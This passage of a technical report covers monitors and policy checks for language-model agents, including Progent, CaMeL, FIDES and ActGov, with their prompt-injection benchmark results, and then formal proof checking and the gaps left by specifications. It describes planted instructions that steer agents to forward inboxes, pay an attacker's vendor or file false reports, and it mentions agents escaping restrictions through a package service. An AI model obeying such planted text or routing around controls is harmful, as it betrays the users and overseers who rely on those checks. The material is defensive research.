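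Testers can change the secret and see whether the assistant's behaviour changes. But a language model's answers vary by chance, so one differing pair of runs proves little, and many pairs yield only statistical evidence. Least privilege, which means giving the assistant access only to what it needs, is often a better solution. If the assistant can see only a calendar marked "free" and "busy", and can't learn the reasons from anywhere else, the times it offers cannot depend on those reasons.

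### Getting the work done

The company also wants the assistant to pay every approved invoice eventually. A monitor that can only stop runs cannot enforce this. However long an invoice has been waiting, the assistant might still pay it tomorrow, so the record of steps never shows a definite violation. An assistant that does nothing complies with every rule in its policy. In a similar example Schneider gives from online commerce, a monitor can prevent a seller who has taken a customer's money from doing anything except provide the service, but it cannot make the seller provide it.

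Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), showed that a monitor can enforce more policies if it can hold actions back and insert its own, as well as stop a run. For example, a rule might require that every payment is eventually followed by an entry in the audit log. If a monitor that can only stop runs allows a payment, the entry may never come, and if it refuses, it may block an assistant that was about to make the entry. A monitor that can also hold back and insert actions can queue the payment, let the assistant continue as if it had gone through, and release both actions once the assistant makes the entry. Databases use the same technique to ensure that a group of changes takes effect completely or not at all.

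The technique can enforce a policy if every endless run that complies with it keeps returning to a point where the run so far satisfies the policy. Ligatti and colleagues call such policies renewal properties. They include all safety properties, but not "the company eventually pays every approved invoice". A busy company may always approve a new invoice before paying the last one, so it may never reach a point where every approved invoice has been paid, even if it eventually pays each one.

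A monitor also can't hold back an action whose results the agent needs before it can continue. In an example from Ligatti and colleagues, a monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, and then decide that the email should never have gone out. Ray makes the same point about AI agents whose payments take effect at once, where no monitor can enforce the rule that "a confirmation eventually follows every payment". What a monitor can enforce therefore depends partly on how the company builds the system around it. For example, Railway waits 48 hours before making deletions permanent, which gives someone time to cancel them.

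### Deadlines and other things a monitor cannot stop

Adding a deadline to a requirement that something eventually happen makes it a safety property. If the company must pay every approved invoice within 30 days, an invoice still unpaid on day 31 has broken the rule. A monitor still can't enforce the rule, because it would have to stop time from passing. Schneider noticed this exception, and *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) built it into the theory by separating actions that a monitor can block from those it can only observe, such as clock ticks.

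Whether a monitor can enforce a rule depends on whether it can block the step that completes a violation. For example, a monitor can enforce a rule that prohibits logging in for three units of time after a failure, because it only has to observe the failure and the clock, and can block the login. It cannot enforce a rule that requires the system to deliver whatever a user requests within three units of time, because it cannot stop the clock from moving past the third unit if nothing has been delivered.

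The payment assistant's monitor may be unable to stop staff from changing a vendor's bank details, but if it detects a change, it can block payments to that vendor for 48 hours after the change. It can't enforce the 30-day deadline, but it can warn somebody on day 25.

### When every rule passes and the payment is still wrong

A registered contractor invoices the company 8,400 euros for resurfacing the car park, but nobody has done the work. The checking program releases the money anyway, because the account and the amount match the company's records and the sum is too small to need a person's approval.

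This is in-policy harm, and it occurs because the monitor has no input that shows whether the work was done. The monitor can compare account numbers and amounts because the request and the company's records both contain them, but neither shows the condition of the car park. The limits in Schneider's theorem are not the cause, because "Never pay for work that nobody has done" is a safety property: any violation is complete when the payment goes out.

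Ray's paper makes a related distinction between rules that a program can check from data, such as a cap on transfers, and rules that require somebody to interpret content, such as a ban on emailing personal information. Whoever judges whether an email contains personal information may be wrong, so a monitor can apply that judgement perfectly and still let personal information out.

As with delivery records for goods, the company could require a completion record before it pays for building work. This would stop the false invoice if the site manager inspected the car park before signing. If the manager signs without looking, the program will find a valid record and pay. *Agenra* (2026) acknowledges the same weakness in a monitor whose core functions have formal proofs: a compromised directory can return the wrong address even when the monitor follows its lookup rule correctly.

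An extra record is most useful when the dishonest party can't influence its source. *ConfGuard* (2026), a monitor for AI agents that plan machinery maintenance, checks whether a value is physically consistent with a calibrated model of the equipment. This can expose a false reading from an approved source if the reading is impossible for that machine. The company could likewise compare the contractor's invoice with the log of vehicles that entered the site. This would catch a contractor who never came, but not one who came and did a bad job.

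More data would not settle every case. If the contractor resurfaced the car park well but the company is moving out next month, every record is true, yet the company should not have ordered the work. No payment rule can cover everything that makes a purchase sensible, which is one reason companies also have people review some requests.

In Aljumaily and colleagues' simulations, the harm that remained under the strictest monitor was of this kind, and they conclude that further checks on the details of each request cannot reduce it. They rated this harm as low, but they scored it by the tool the agent used. Every false report scored three out of ten regardless of its content, so the score could greatly understate the damage from a false report that a lift is safe to use, for example.

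Rules can at least limit how much a false invoice costs. If the program blocks payments of more than 20,000 euros a month to any vendor, a contractor who bills for imaginary work can take no more than that each month, however convincing the invoices are. The rules therefore allow the company to claim that no vendor will receive more than 20,000 euros a month through the assistant, but not that it pays only for real work.

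## How well do rule-based checks hold around language-model agents?

In most designs that put a monitor around an agent, the model proposes an action, a conventional program checks whether the policy allows it, and another program carries it out. The payment assistant already works like this.

### The command-gate theorem

*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, from February 2026, contains a theorem about what this arrangement guarantees. The organisation draws up a finite list A of action types, such as "read document" or "send email", and specifies the parameters for each. It then writes a function σ that returns "allow" or "deny" based on the action, its parameters and the context, which includes the user's identity and the labels on the data involved. The model can only choose actions from the list and fill in their parameters. Once σ returns "allow",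 a trusted adapter, rather than the model, writes the command that the tool receives.

According to the theorem, no sequence of model outputs can make the system execute an action a if either of these holds:

- a is not in A
- σ(a, parameters, context) = deny

The theorem assumes that σ is implemented correctly, meaning that it always gives the same verdict for the same input, contains no language model, and receives every action before that action runs.

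Under those assumptions the proof is almost immediate, because every tool call must go through σ and persuasive text cannot change σ's rules. Making the assumptions true is harder. The agents that got out through OpenAI's package service, for example, found a route that the restrictions did not cover. And because σ relies on the labels in its context, it can apply its rules correctly and still allow a harmful action if somebody has mislabelled the data.

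The paper calls this "an authorization guarantee, not a behavioral guarantee". The model can still keep proposing payments to a thief, and a permitted email can still contain a lie. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the agent will get anything done, since a σ that always returns "deny" satisfies it. The paper therefore sets separate targets for usefulness on representative tasks. Wrongful blocks should stay below 5%, and the agent's success rate should fall by less than 10%.

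### Four kinds of rule

The simplest policy is an allow-list of tools. It can stop the payment assistant from deleting files, but it can't distinguish a payment to a supplier from a payment to a thief, because both use the same tool.

An argument check tests the values in a request. For example, it can require that the account be in the vendor register or that the amount be within a limit.

A permission bound to the task is narrower still. While handling an invoice, the assistant may propose only one payment, to that invoice's vendor and against its purchase order. If a planted instruction tells it to pay a different registered vendor who is working with the attacker, the account passes the register check, but the payment is outside the permission for this task. The drawback is that a person or program has to work out what each new task requires.

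A system can label each value with where it came from and who may read it, then copy those labels onto anything it derives from the value, as in taint tracking. A rule can then require the account number in a payment to come from the register, and block a number that the model copied from an email.

### Progent, CaMeL and FIDES

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) combines argument checks with permissions tied to the task. In its running example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first the policy allows the agent only to search for that email. The agent then finds that the list includes posting a summary of the user's recent emails on Slack, a workplace messaging service, so it needs permission to read emails and post messages.

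A language model drafts the initial policy and proposes each change. A solver, which is a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, then compares the new policy with the old one. The new policy takes effect immediately if it permits nothing that the old one prohibited, and otherwise needs approval. For example, one of the user's emails might contain a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if the model follows that instruction, it cannot add permission to forward the inbox without triggering a request for approval. In the researchers' tests, only 6% of the changes needed approval.

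In CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), the model turns the user's request into a short program before it reads any untrusted data. An interpreter runs the program, labels each value with its source and who may read it, and checks the policy before every tool call. Because the program is already written, an email can supply the text of a message but can't add a step. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives this way of planning as an example of "solution as code", whose advantage is that a conventional tool can analyse the plan.

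FIDES, a Microsoft system described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), also uses labels. Once the planning model has read untrusted text, everything it proposes counts as untrusted, and the policy blocks consequential actions such as bank transfers. That rule alone would stop much ordinary work, so FIDES stores untrusted text in named variables, which the model can pass to a tool without reading the contents. To forward three emails to a colleague, the model needs only the name of the variable that contains them. If it needs information from an email, it can query a second model that has no access to tools.

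The calendar example illustrated a limitation of labels. FIDES tracks data that the agent copies from one place to another, but not what an observer could infer from the agent's choice of actions. CaMeL's developers demonstrated two similar leaks in their own system.

All three teams tested their systems on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated tasks in banking, travel, Slack and general office software, which testers combine with planted instructions. The table gives the results the developers reported. The figures for CaMeL are secondhand, taken from *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026), which compares these systems.

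| System | Successful attacks | Tasks completed, without and with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | None of the kinds it is meant to stop | 84% and 77% |
| FIDES | 152 without it, 0 with it | Office software 75% and 59%; travel 70% and 41%; banking 99% and 53%; Slack 93% and 48% |
| Progent | 39.9% without it, 1.0% with it | Little change |

The rows are not directly comparable, because the CaMeL figures are for a more capable model than the figures in the other two rows. CaMeL also used about 2.8 times as much text as an undefended agent, and developers pay by the amount of text.

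FIDES missed the 10% target, losing between a fifth and a half of the tasks. Much of this loss was intentional. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy prohibits. A better reasoning model raised completion of the travel tasks from 41% to 68% because it was better at working with variables it couldn't read.

The figure of zero attacks may also understate the risk a company would face. Costa and colleagues labelled a type of data as untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used it, so their labels covered every place where an attack would arrive. A company setting up its own labels has no list of those places. Progent's 1.0%, by contrast, overstates the risk, because Shi and colleagues assumed a user who approves every expansion of the policy without looking. No attack succeeded when a person reviewed the policies properly.

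### Results on harder tasks

AgentDojo suits systems that plan ahead. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way. An agent asked to pay the bill in a named file, for example, can plan both steps, reading the file and sending the money, before it starts.

A harder benchmark than AgentDojo has 60 tasks involving shopping, GitHub (a site where programmers share code) and daily life. The tasks take an average of 7.1 steps, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo, and give the agent 33 tools instead of 20. Every task also includes an instruction from a third party that the agent has to follow, such as a message on a checkout page asking it to log in first. Almost all of the ten defences tested either let too many attacks through or blocked too much legitimate work. CaMeL did poorly because it commits to a plan at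 the start, and Progent did poorly because the model that drafts its policies had difficulty choosing the right permissions from a larger set of tools.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured both problems in *ActGov*, using four models. Agents protected by Progent completed 3% to 22% of the AgentDyn tasks, compared with 47% to 77% for undefended agents. Agents protected by CaMeL completed none. Even on AgentDojo, agents protected by CaMeL completed 18% to 31% of tasks, far below the 77% that CaMeL's developers had reported.

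Some of that gap may come from the test. Zhang and colleagues had to adapt CaMeL to their own software, used different models, and were comparing it with a system they had designed, so I would not treat the zero as CaMeL's best performance. But Li and colleagues had already identified the cause, which is part of CaMeL's design.

In the same tests, the planted instructions succeeded in only 4% to 11% of AgentDyn runs and 3% to 7% of AgentDojo runs without any defence, which makes the case for monitors less clear. Progent's developers had measured 39.9% on an older model. For one of the four models, Progent reduced successful attacks on AgentDyn from 8.6% to 1.4%, but the share of tasks completed fell from 77% to 22%. Few companies would accept that trade-off if attackers used only the benchmark's instructions. Real attackers choose their own, so they could succeed more often than the undefended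 rate in these tests.

Narisetty and colleagues retested Progent on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that anyone can download and run, using an attack designed with knowledge of how Progent works. Progent reduced the success rate of standard attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the tailored attack did no better, at 2.6%. Task completion under attack fell from 45% to 27%, and the agent needed about 15 times as many calls to a model.

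This is encouraging for Progent, but the test covered only eight user tasks in each of three areas. The researchers point out that their tailored attack may have been weak. They also work for a company whose security products take the same approach.

### Four monitors under the same attacks

CaMeL, FIDES and Progent differ in too many ways for a comparison to show which kind of rule is responsible for their results. Aljumaily and colleagues kept the tasks and attacks the same and changed only the defence. Their environment has 13 tasks and 12 simulated tools. Some tools read files, emails, web pages and databases, and others can send email, delete files, change a configuration or adjust a setting on industrial equipment.

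The four monitors differ in strictness. The loosest is an allow-list of tools. The second is a simple argument check, and the third is a hardened version of it, designed to resist requests that disguise their contents. The strictest gives the agent only the permissions its current task needs and restricts where confidential data can go.

Two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, acted as the agent. Each model went through 156 attack episodes and 78 ordinary ones with each defence. A separate program judged, without using the monitors' verdicts, whether the system had done anything that the user's request did not authorise. Two of the researchers also labelled 200 episodes by hand, recording whether the model had proposed the attacker's action, and agreed with the automatic labels at least 96% of the time.

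The table shows how often the model proposed the attacker's action and how often the attacker's goal got through.

| Defence | Smaller model: proposed | Smaller model: got through | Larger model: proposed | Larger model: got through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 66% | 86% | 86% |
| Allow-list of tools | 63% | 42% | 88% | 67% |
| Simple argument check | 67% | 10% | 81% | 21% |
| Hardened argument check | 67% | 9% | 81% | 22% |
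| Permissions bound to the task | 64% | 1.3% | 84% | 7.7% |
| Warning in the prompt | 65% | 65% | 55% | 55% |
| Warning and marked text | 47% | 42% | 42% | 40% |
| Marked text and detector | 12% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Strictest monitor, marked text and detector | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With the strictest monitor in place, both models still proposed the attacker's action in most episodes, but hardly any of those proposals took effect. Attacks succeeded in 2 of 156 episodes for the smaller model and 12 of 156 for the larger one. All 14 were cases of in-policy harm from a single task, in which the planted text asked the agent to write a false pressure reading into a report it had permission to write. Each task had 12 episodes (156 across 13 tasks), so the larger model apparently wrote the false report every time.

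The difference between 1.3% and 7.7% illustrates what the command-gate theorem covers. The monitor determined which attacks could succeed, and these were the same for both models, but how often they succeeded depended on how readily each model complied. An organisation could therefore claim, without testing the model, that the agent will not change a setting outside its permissions, but it would need to test the model to claim a rate of false reports.

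The two argument checks look equally good in the table only because the models proposed the attacker's actions in a plain form. The researchers also gave each monitor 33 attack variants, many of which expressed a forbidden request less obviously. The allow-list would have admitted 27 of them, the simple argument check 18, the hardened check 6 and the strictest monitor 1. A company that tested its monitor only with agents like these would have seen no reason to write the hardened version.

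The larger model finished 99% of ordinary tasks with or without the strictest monitor. The smaller model finished 71% with the monitor and 50% without it, because the monitor blocked unauthorised actions that the model often took even when nobody was attacking.

This looks far better than the results for FIDES or Progent on AgentDyn, probably mainly because of the policy. The researchers had 13 known tasks, and they gave the strictest monitor the same permissions that the judging program used to decide what counted as an attack. They acknowledge that this accounts for part of the near-zero result. The experiment therefore shows how well a monitor can work when its policy is right, but not how a company would arrive at such a policy.

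### Guardrails in the same experiment

A warning in the prompt barely affected the smaller model, which proposed the attacker's action in 65% of episodes instead of 67%. The larger model's rate fell from 86% to 55%. Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text to help the model recognise it, reduced both rates further. The strongest guardrail combined spotlighting with a detector, a copy of the model that classified incoming text as safe or unsafe.

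On the larger model, that combination did better than the strictest monitor. It let no attacks through in 156 episodes, and the agent completed every ordinary task. It also stopped the false pressure report, which no monitor could do, because the detector examines the text carrying the instruction and not just the resulting action. On the smaller model, it let through 10% of attacks, and the agent completed 37% of ordinary tasks, down from 50%.

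The researchers expected repeated attempts to wear guardrails down and built this assumption into their simulation. They used the measured rates to estimate how often an attacker would succeed within ten attempts, choosing the most effective type of attack each time. Against the prompt warning alone, the estimates were 91% for the smaller model and 85% for the larger. Against spotlighting and the detector, they were 38% and 0%, so the assumption was wrong for these attacks.

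By the 3/n rule, no failures in 156 trials gives an upper bound of about 2% on the failure rate, and only for attacks like those in the test. The trials came from just 13 tasks, so they were less informative than 156 independent trials. The researchers wrote every attack in advance and did not adapt it to the defence. In work that Aljumaily and colleagues cite, adaptive attackers defeated twelve published guardrails, most of them more than 90% of the time.

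Guardrails are still worth having behind a monitor. With all three defences in place, no attack succeeded against either model. The guardrails stopped the false reports that the monitor had to permit, and the monitor would still have blocked forbidden actions if the guardrails had failed. However, the smaller model completed only 44% of ordinary tasks with all three defences, compared with 71% with the monitor alone.

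Neither model is close to the frontier in late 2026. A frontier model would probably follow fewer planted instructions, but it would also be better at finding gaps in a monitor's coverage, which static attacks on small models don't test. The counts may also be slightly low, because 13% of the smaller model's attack episodes ended in output that the researchers could not interpret.

### What happens when rules are missing

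Aljumaily and colleagues used a simulation to estimate the effect of an incomplete policy. They assumed their strongest attacker, who controls the model completely. Each action has a severity from 0 to 10, and the harm in an episode is the severity of the worst action that gets through. They removed rules at random from the strictest monitor.

| Share of rules present | Average harm |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 |
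| 80% | 1.62 |
| 60% | 3.21 |
| 40% | 5.32 |
| 20% | 7.60 |
| 0% | 10.00 |

Harm more than doubled when one in five rules was missing. The numbers depend on the researchers' severity scale and choice of tasks, but the pattern makes sense because a monitor can't enforce a rule that nobody wrote. With an allow-list, by contrast, gaps in the policy leave tasks unfinished.

Complete policies are harder to write for agents than for ordinary software. Christodorescu and colleagues compare an agent with a phone app. An app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs once, and others can inspect its code to check that it needs them. An agent's permissions can be based only on the user's latest request. If the user asks it to comment on issue 745 in a software project, it needs permission only to open that page and write in its comment box. If the user then asks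 for a summary of the issue, the right permissions change, and by then the agent has read text that an attacker may have written.

It can also be unclear where to apply the rules. Some agents operate a web browser by clicking and typing, and a rule about clicks is useless if the monitor can't tell what a click will do. One system that Christodorescu and colleagues discuss checks the messages the browser sends to the website, where a request to delete a project is recognisable however the agent triggered it.

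The payment assistant avoids most of these difficulties because it does one job with a few tools, so the company can write its rules by hand. A person can't write policies fast enough for a general office assistant that has 33 tools and gets a new task every few minutes.

### Policies drafted by a model

Language models can write policies quickly, but those policies are as untrusted as anything else the models produce. Progent deals with this by requiring approval for new permissions during a task. ActGov, designed by Zhang and colleagues, drafts and checks policies before the agent starts work.

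A model proposes rules after reading descriptions of the tools, records of ordinary tasks and examples of successful attacks. The rules refer to a fixed set of facts about each action, such as whether it sends data outside the company and whether its parameters came from an untrusted source. Each fact has only a few possible values, so a solver can check every combination for one where the rules would violate a stated security requirement. The model must revise the rules until the solver finds no violation, which proves that they meet the requirement for every combination of those facts. An administrator then reviews the rules, which stay fixed while the agent works.

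On AgentDyn, at most 0.7% of attacks succeeded against ActGov with any of the four models. Agents completed between 43% and 67% of the tasks, which was within four percentage points of the undefended result for three of the models. For the fourth, completion fell from 77% to 60%. Progent and CaMeL did much worse in the same tests.

ActGov had the advantage of being tested on the same benchmark used to develop its policies. The researchers developed the policies on half of the task-attack pairs and tested them on the other half, so the same user task could appear in both. When they applied the AgentDojo policies to AgentDyn, no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 10% of the tasks, compared with 60% under the policies developed for AgentDyn. Applying the AgentDyn policies to AgentDojo reduced completion there from 76% to 22%. A company that gives its agent a new type of work will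 therefore probably need to develop the policy again.

ActGov also uses a language model while the agent is running. Conventional software fills in most of the facts, but the model supplies those that require understanding text, including where a parameter came from. If planted text misleads the model into recording that an account number came from the user, ActGov will correctly apply its rules to a false fact. The solver's proof covers only the rules, so it doesn't protect against this error. A security claim that relies on one of the model's facts has to count the model as part of the trusted base, which the command-gate theorem does not allow.

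In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) use a model to translate an organisation's written policy into Cedar, a fairly readable access-rule language that Amazon released. Conventional software checks the draft for errors, contradictions and rules that have no effect. A second model then acts as a guardrail by judging whether the rules match the meaning of the original text, so this step has the same uncertainty as other guardrails.

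Mondl and colleagues tried this on an 88-rule policy for an agent that works with medical records. Earlier researchers had turned 23 of those rules into code by hand, and none of the runs they recorded with that code in force violated those 23 rules. Mondl and colleagues replayed the same runs through their Cedar rules, which covered more of the policy. The Cedar rules blocked 56% of the runs on ordinary tasks and 86% of the runs on adversarial tasks.

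They present this as evidence of better coverage, and 23 rules do leave much of an 88-rule policy unenforced. But the Cedar rules also blocked between 94% and 100% of the ordinary runs in which the agent tried to change a record. Two of the rules that fired most often require the agent to restate the patient's identity and obtain confirmation before any change. The recorded agents may never have done either, in which case the blocks were correct. Because the runs were recorded, the agent couldn't respond to a refusal by asking for confirmation, as a live agent could have.

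Mondl and colleagues measured coverage rather than completed tasks, so the test can't distinguish a thorough policy from one that would bring a hospital's work to a halt. Checks for contradictions can't do so either, because a set of rules that blocks every prescription can be consistent. Before such a policy goes live, somebody who knows the work has to review the refused actions and identify those a doctor would have wanted the agent to carry out.

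## When can an output be checked without knowing how it was produced?

Some problems are hard to solve but easy to check. Suppose the company in the payment example has paid a supplier 14,310 euros for several invoices and has no record of which ones. With 40 open invoices, there are about a trillion combinations. The model proposes four invoices, and a small program adds them up. If the total is 14,310 euros, they match the payment, whether the model searched carefully, guessed, or followed planted text.

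However, the program has checked only the sum. With so many possible combinations, others probably add up to the same total, and the payment may have been for one of those. Such a check removes the need to trust the model, but only for the property it tests.

### How Lean accepts or rejects a proof

Mathematical proof is the clearest case. In Lean, the language for computer-checked proofs mentioned earlier, every expression has a type, just as 7 has the type "whole number" in many programming languages. A mathematical statement is also a type, and a proof of it is an expression of that type. Lean's core program, the kernel, computes the type of the proposed proof and compares it with the statement.

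This small theorem states that if p and q are both true, then q and p are both true:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The statement comes before the `:=` and the proof comes after it. The letter h stands for the assumption that p and q are true. The kernel checks the proof in four steps:

1. The second part of h, written h.2, is a proof of q.
2. The first part, h.1, is a proof of p.
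3. The pair ⟨h.2, h.1⟩ is therefore a proof of "q and p".
4. This matches the statement, so the kernel accepts the proof.

If a model wrote ⟨h.1, h.2⟩ instead, that would prove "p and q", which doesn't match the statement, so the kernel would reject it. A rejection shows only that this proof fails, and the theorem may still be true.

Models usually write short commands that other software expands into a full proof. Mistakes in that software don't make the result unsafe, because the proof checker's kernel verifies the expanded proof. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) considers writing such proofs one of the best uses for language models, because the checker rejects invalid proofs and the model has to try again.

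The method works even for proofs too long for anyone to read. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 129 pages long, and mathematicians needed months to verify it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how its model Claude took 11 days to write a complete Lean proof with 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Reading that proof at one line per second would take about five months without a break.

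### What people still have to trust

A bug in the kernel could let a false proof through, so the kernel is part of the trusted base. It is much smaller than the proofs it checks, and people can run the same proof through a second checker written by someone else.

The trusted base also includes the axioms, statements that the kernel accepts without proof, as the Ethereum Foundation explains in a review of Lean proofs about a system called SP1. Mathematics needs a few axioms, but a model that can't prove a result could declare it as an axiom instead. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and a reviewer should check that list for any that don't belong.

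The kernel cannot check whether the statement being proved expresses what people meant. If somebody has defined a "registered account" as any account with a valid number, a proof that the company pays only registered accounts does not rule out payments to accounts the company never registered.

Proofs about software also depend on a description of the machine that runs it. In the SP1 review, the Ethereum Foundation lists the translation of the official specification for RISC-V, a processor design, among the proofs' assumptions. It also found that the proofs relied on unproved assumptions about the consistency of memory and the contents of certain lookup tables.

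Proof checking lets a company use an untrusted model to build part of its trusted base. A model could write the payment assistant's checking program and a proof that the program never releases money to an account missing from the vendor register. The company would then rely on the kernel, the axioms, the statement, the description of the machine, and the register, but not on the model.

### Proofs for 123 software libraries

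Until recently, proofs about ordinary software took experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source code libraries.

The project started from existing fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to find crashes. The researchers turned each test's expected outcome into a statement that, for any input under 64 MB, the program will exit normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers build into their own code). Claude wrote the proofs, and the kernel of Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean, checked them. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work took a few weeks and covered 239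 entry points, the places where a test feeds input into a library.

OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports a total of about 180 million lines of proof. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including one in the libexpat library that let certain inputs write past the end of their allocated memory.

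The guarantee applies only to programs compiled for RISC-V that run as a single thread, with a fixed amount of memory and a modelled version of Linux. According to OpenNET, it does not cover problems from multithreading, code that a program loads as it starts, or faulty hardware. Most office servers have other types of processor, so they run different compiled versions of these libraries, which the proofs do not cover.

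A program can also exit normally with the wrong answer. For example, a library could read 8,400 euros on an invoice as 840 without crashing, and the theorem would still hold.

Anthropic is publishing the proofs for the programs that needed no changes and has invited others to verify them. Anyone can check the proofs with their own copy of Rocq, without trusting Anthropic or Claude.

### Static analysis, simulation and tests

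Most of what a model produces comes without a proof, and an organisation has to use weaker checks.

Static analysis examines code without running it. For example, a tool might search for places where text from a web form goes straight into a database command. Some tools can rule out one type of error for every input, which is close to a proof. For most tools, a pass means only that they found none of the patterns they look for.

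Many security flaws have no such pattern. A customer portal might let any logged-in user read another customer's invoices by changing a number in the web address. Nothing crashes, and each line of code looks normal. This is a logic bug, in which software breaks an unwritten rule about how it should behave. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. It compares four ways of finding them with language models, of which the simplest worked best. Such a search is a guardrail, so a clean result is only weak evidence that the code is secure.

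Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, measured how much a static check can miss even when combined with a proof. They used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A programmer writes postconditions, which state what must be true when the program finishes, and the verifier tries to prove them. In the researchers' system, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote both the program and a separate specification, and a static check rejected any program whose postconditions didn't refer to that specification.

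On one set of exercises, 124 of the 1,080 programs that passed both the verifier and the static check (11.5%) failed hidden tests. On a set of contest problems, 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) failed. Some of these failures may have come from translating the programs into another language, or from errors in the tests. But the static check could only establish that a postcondition mentioned the specification, so it would have accepted a postcondition that is true of every possible output.

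A simulation runs a design in a computer model of the world. If the model is accurate, a pass shows that the design works in the simulated cases. A delivery schedule that works in simulations of normal traffic may still fail when a bridge closes.

Tests run the real program, so they don't depend on a model of it, but they too cover only the cases somebody chose. For example, Vempaty and colleagues reproduced an earlier method for writing Python programs and used it to make 1,640 attempts at a standard set of short exercises. Of these, 1,519 passed the original tests, but only 1,270 passed a fuller set.

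At least 249 of the 1,519 programs that passed the original tests, or about 16%, were therefore wrong. The original tests also missed at least two thirds of the faulty programs, because they passed at least 249 of the 370 that the fuller tests failed. The 16% figure is lower mainly because most of the programs were right. A company that wants to know how good its tests are needs the share of faulty programs they miss, because the share of passing programs that are wrong will change whenever the company changes the model.

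Both sets of tests checked for wrong answers on small exercises, not for security flaws. The usual tests of a customer portal would confirm that customers can see their own invoices. They would find the flaw in the portal only if somebody had included a test that logs in as one customer and requests another customer's invoices.

### A sorting routine that loses invoices

Even a perfect proof leaves a specification gap, the difference between what the specification requires and what people want. Suppose a company asks a model for a routine that sorts invoices by due date and a proof that the output is in order. The formal specification requires each date in the output to be no later than the next.

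Four invoices are due in 30, 10, 20 and 10 days. All of these outputs satisfy the specification:

| Output | In order? | What happened to the invoices |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 20, 30 | Yes | All four are there |
| 10, 20, 30 | Yes | One is missing |
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | Yes | Two are missing and two are invented |
| Empty list | Yes | All four are missing |

The easiest routine to prove correct is one that always returns an empty list, because an empty list contains no dates in the wrong order. Lean would correctly accept the proof.

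To fix this, the specification has to require each date to appear the same number of times in the output as in the input. If it only requires every date in one list to appear in the other, 10, 20, 30 still passes.

The specification still has a gap because it mentions only dates, and the company is sorting invoices. A routine could keep all four dates, put them in order, and replace every bank account number with a thief's. To rule this out, the specification has to count whole invoices, including the account numbers. A routine that loses, invents or alters an invoice then no longer meets the specification.

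Vempaty and colleagues found a more extreme gap in the method they reproduced. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the 1,640 programs, but 94.7% of those it accepted had no postcondition. For these programs, Dafny proved basic properties, such as that the program eventually stops, but nothing about the answer. The example in the model's prompt had no postcondition either, so the model wasn't cheating. The researchers blame the practice of reporting "verified" as a single number.

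Specifications can also be correct for the parts of a system they cover but omit the part that fails. In April 2026, KelpDAO, a cryptocurrency project, lost $292 million through its bridge, which moves assets between blockchains. Runtime Verification, a firm that specialises in formal software proofs, found that every audited component on the blockchain had performed as specified. The attackers had compromised the systems around those components. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that failures in complex systems often come from unexpected interactions between components that each meet their requirements.

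### When the AI also writes the specification

If a person writes the specification and a model writes the code and the proof, the model can exploit only the weaknesses that the person left in the specification. If the model writes the specification too, it can introduce weaknesses itself.

In an example from *Spec-Harness* (2026), a model wrote a specification for a routine that swaps capital and small letters. The specification required a small letter to become a capital letter, but not necessarily the matching one, so "a" could become "Q". For other characters, it allowed any result or excluded the input. The verifier accepted this specification and another that required nothing.

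Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave three models 903 faulty programs, each with a description of what the program should do. They asked the models to write specifications without telling them about the faults. A specification that matched the description should have made the faulty program fail verification.

| Model | Specifications in valid form | Faulty program verified | Specification had copied the fault | Specification was too weak |
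|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 727 | 33 (4.5%) | 27 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 513 | 69 (13.5%) | 36 | 33 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 490 | 83 (16.9%) | 48 | 35 |

More often than not, a faulty program passed because the model had described what the code did instead of what it should have done. Failed verifications were not very reliable either. For each model, the researchers could classify the specification as matching the description for only about a quarter of the 903 programs. Many of the others failed verification because the specification was wrong. The researchers had switched off the models' extended reasoning, so a current model at full effort might do better.

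Choosing specifications by whether they verify can make the problem worse. On 500 correct programs, GPT-5.5's specifications verified 183 times when it saw only the code and 126 times when it also saw the description. Specifications that restate the code are easier to prove, so a developer who keeps whatever passes will tend to keep specifications that are useless for finding faults in the code.

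The same thing can happen with tests. A model may wrongly apply the 10,000-euro limit to each invoice line instead of the whole payment in both the program and the tests, and every test will then pass. A second model might make the same mistake.

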